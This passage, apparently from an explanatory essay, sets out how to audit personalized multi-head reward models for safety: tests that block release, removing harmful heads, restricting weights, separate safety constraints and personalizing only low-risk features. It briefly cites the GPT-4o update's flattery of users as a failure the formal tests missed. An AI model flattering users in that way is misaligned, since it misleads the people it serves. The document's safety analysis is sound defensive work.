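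Some heads will almost certainly fail, if only because they are reversed copies of sound ones. The auditor can remove such a copy and keep the original. A component that favours sound career advice but harmful medical advice is unsafe with either sign, so the auditor should remove both copies. The auditor then recalculates the worst case from the remaining heads and continues the audit. The table lists proposed grounds for blocking release, though the exact thresholds are matters of judgement.

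| Step | Test | Result that should block release |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Choices between harmful and sound responses | Annotators mostly chose harm in some domain, and the developer did not correct this before training the backbone |
| Single heads | 100 matched pairs in each domain | A remaining head ranks 30 or fewer pairs soundly in any domain |
| Combinations | Largest average margin under the permitted weights | The margin is clearly positive in any domain, with no separate safeguard |
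| Adaptation | At least 300 harmless and 300 harmful adaptation sets | Any harmless set makes the reward favour harm in a domain, or harmful sets do so with no separate safeguard |
| Policy | Policies trained with equal, typical and worst fitted weights | Held-out judges find more harmful answers than before training |
| Backbone | Comparison with the version tested | The backbone has changed since the tests |

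The adaptation test needs many sets because even rare failures can affect many people in a large service. If none of 300 independent harmless sets causes a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1 per cent. In a service with a million users, that limit is 10,000 users. With 30,000 sets, again with no failures, it falls to 100 users. The extra sets need little extra computation if the auditor draws them from pairs that the heads have already scored. These limits hold only if the simulated users resemble real ones.

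An unexplained warning from people who have used the policy should delay release until someone has investigated it, even if the test scores are good. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong that the formal tests had missed.

### Repairing the data or removing heads

Relabelling is the remedy with the best direct evidence, which comes from Movva and colleagues' label flips on LMArena. Removing suspect pairs seems less effective, since Shi and colleagues gained little over random removal, though their models started with much higher safety scores. Both studies used single-head models. For Decomposed Reward Models, the developer would have to relabel the data before training the backbone, because the components hardly depend on the labels.

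Removing a harmful head is simpler. Shen and colleagues proposed it for MiCRo, but no published study appears to have tested whether it makes a multi-head model safer. Removal should work best when the harmful preference is concentrated in one head, and training penalties that give heads separate roles, like those in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, might help concentrate it. Removal does little when the harm is spread across many heads. In the example of 100 heads with margins of −0.1, deleting ten lowers the worst signed combination only from 1.0 to 0.95.

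### Restricting the weights

For spread-out harm, restricting the combination makes more sense. Banning negative weights would change the worst case in that example from +1.0 to −0.1. But users with opposite tastes would then need separate heads, and the ban would not protect against a head that is already harmful.

A narrower rule would allow negative weights but require the combined margin in every domain to be no higher than a set negative number. Suppose a user's fitted weights give the 100 heads a combined average margin of +0.3, and the developer requires −0.2. If each head's own average margin is −0.1, adding 0.05 to every weight changes the combined margin by 100 × 0.05 × (−0.1) = −0.5, which is just enough. No adjustment with a smaller sum of squares would meet the requirement. The user would keep most of her other preferences because each weight moves only slightly. The rule is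 derived mathematically and appears to be untested, and it controls only the average over the test pairs.

### A separate safety constraint

Another option is to judge safety separately from the personal reward. If a safety score is simply added to that reward, a strong enough personal preference for the harmful response can outweigh it. For example, if the safety score favours the sound response by 2 and a user's reward heads favour the harmful one by 1.5, the sound response wins by 0.5. For a user with the same tastes but weights twice as large, the harmful response wins by 1.

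Lin and Brown note that adding rewards requires carefully tuning the balance between them, especially when their scales differ. They also warn that a safety reward learned from a crowd can include the crowd's other preferences, which may conflict with the new task.

A constraint avoids the problem of scale. When a system selects among several candidate answers, it can first discard those below a fixed safety score and then choose the remaining answer with the highest personal reward. The user's weights, however large, don't affect which answers are discarded. In policy training, the equivalent is to maximize the personal reward while keeping the safety score above a limit.

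*Pragma-VL* criticizes Safe RLHF-V, a method of this type, for requiring a lot of computation, being difficult to configure and ignoring context. A fixed limit can also block legitimate answers if the safety model is too cautious.

*Pragma-VL* instead varies the weights on its helpfulness and harmlessness heads with the request. GPT-4o labelled each response with one of five pairs of weights. On validation pairs with a clear difference in score, the resulting model agreed with the labelled preference 96.3 per cent of the time, compared with 79.1 per cent for a model with one score. GPT-4o also produced the validation labels, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o more than safety. One of the five pairs of weights puts all the weight on helpfulness, so the harmlessness head would offer no protection if the model mistook a dangerous request for an ordinary one and used that pair.

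For unlabelled heads, a fixed constraint seems the safer choice, because it doesn't require anyone to know what each head means. The safety model should preferably have its own backbone, so that a fault in the backbone the heads share can't disable both models. This combination still needs testing, and the constraint can only stop harms that its safety model recognizes.

### Heads and weights that people can read

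Developers could also avoid unlabelled heads. A concept-bottleneck model first predicts named qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and then calculates the reward from those predictions. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) reduces the annotation work by requesting only the labels that should reduce the model's uncertainty most. It reports that the model learns the concepts more efficiently and predicts preferences just as well. This makes named heads more practical, but it isn't evidence that they are safer. A label can be inaccurate outside the training data, as happened with harmlessness, and a harm that falls under none of the chosen concepts would still be hard to see.

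*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps named heads but changes how much each one counts. The researchers used Llama 3 70B to rate responses from two safety datasets on ten rules, such as preventing discrimination. When a rule's ratings were spread more evenly, and so had higher entropy, they tended to match people's choices less accurately. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other. *ENCORE* therefore gives rule k a weight proportional to exp(−Hₖ/2), where Hₖ is the entropy of its ratings. If there were only two rules, with entropies of 0.5 and 2, their weights would be about 0.68 and 0.32. This weighting did better than equal and random weights on RewardBench's safety tasks.

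Entropy can't identify a harmful head, because reversing every rating leaves the entropy unchanged. A rule that perfectly rewards harm would get the same weight as one that perfectly penalizes it. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and would get the highest weight of all, even though it distinguishes nothing. *ENCORE*'s theorem treats a rule with maximum entropy as one that can't tell correct responses from incorrect ones, but a rule can spread its ratings evenly and still rank every pair correctly. The method is reasonable for combining rules that people have already checked, but it would be a poor way to screen unlabelled heads.

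### Personalizing only low-risk features

The most cautious form of personalization keeps most of the reward the same for everyone. Movva and colleagues looked for features on which the annotators of Community Alignment disagreed. The annotators disagreed most about whether an answer should use paragraphs or bulleted lists, and their opinions varied almost twice as much as on the next feature. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs.

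They first fitted a shared model to the less active half of the annotators. For each remaining annotator, they then adjusted only the weight on paragraphs versus lists, using one to 16 of that person's conversations. With 16 conversations, this improved AUC by up to 1.1 per cent. (AUC measures how well a model separates the two possible choices, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When there were few examples, choosing conversations in which the formats differed most gave larger gains.

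A gain of 1.1 per cent is small, and Movva and colleagues concede that less transparent methods may achieve more. But on the same dataset, Eldagla and colleagues found almost no gain in accuracy from letting the whole reward vary by user. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but there is little sign that restricting personalization to one feature reduces performance much on that dataset. The safety benefit is easy to calculate. If the formatting feature has an average harmful margin of 0.05 and its weight can vary only between −1 and 1, personalization can shift the combined margin by at most 0.1.

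Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for going much further. An average of many people's preferences may suit nobody, and someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. More than convenience can be at stake, since a patient may need medical information that fits their literacy and culture. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent from personalization on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized writing and other language tasks. She argues that a shared model also manipulates people, by making them more alike. In one study she cites, prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

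These are good reasons to personalize, but not to let every head vary. Gârbacea herself would keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of other people the same for everyone, while freely personalizing style, tone, length, format and level of expertise. The disagreement is about areas in between, such as political values and emotionally charged conversations. Movva and colleagues would start with low-risk features and leave politics out, while Gârbacea would allow personalization in these areas if users can see and correct what the system has learned and safeguards prevent it from reinforcing harmful patterns.

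Her limits are hard to apply to unlabelled heads, because developers must know what a head rewards before they can decide who may change it. Even the apparently safe category needs testing. GPT-4o's flattery could have passed for a preference about tone, and a head that adjusts answers to a user's expertise might also remove warnings about doses. Developers could therefore reasonably start with features like formatting and add others as they pass the tests. Someone who wants blunter answers would have to wait until the developer had checked that the bluntness head does not also favour bad medical advice.
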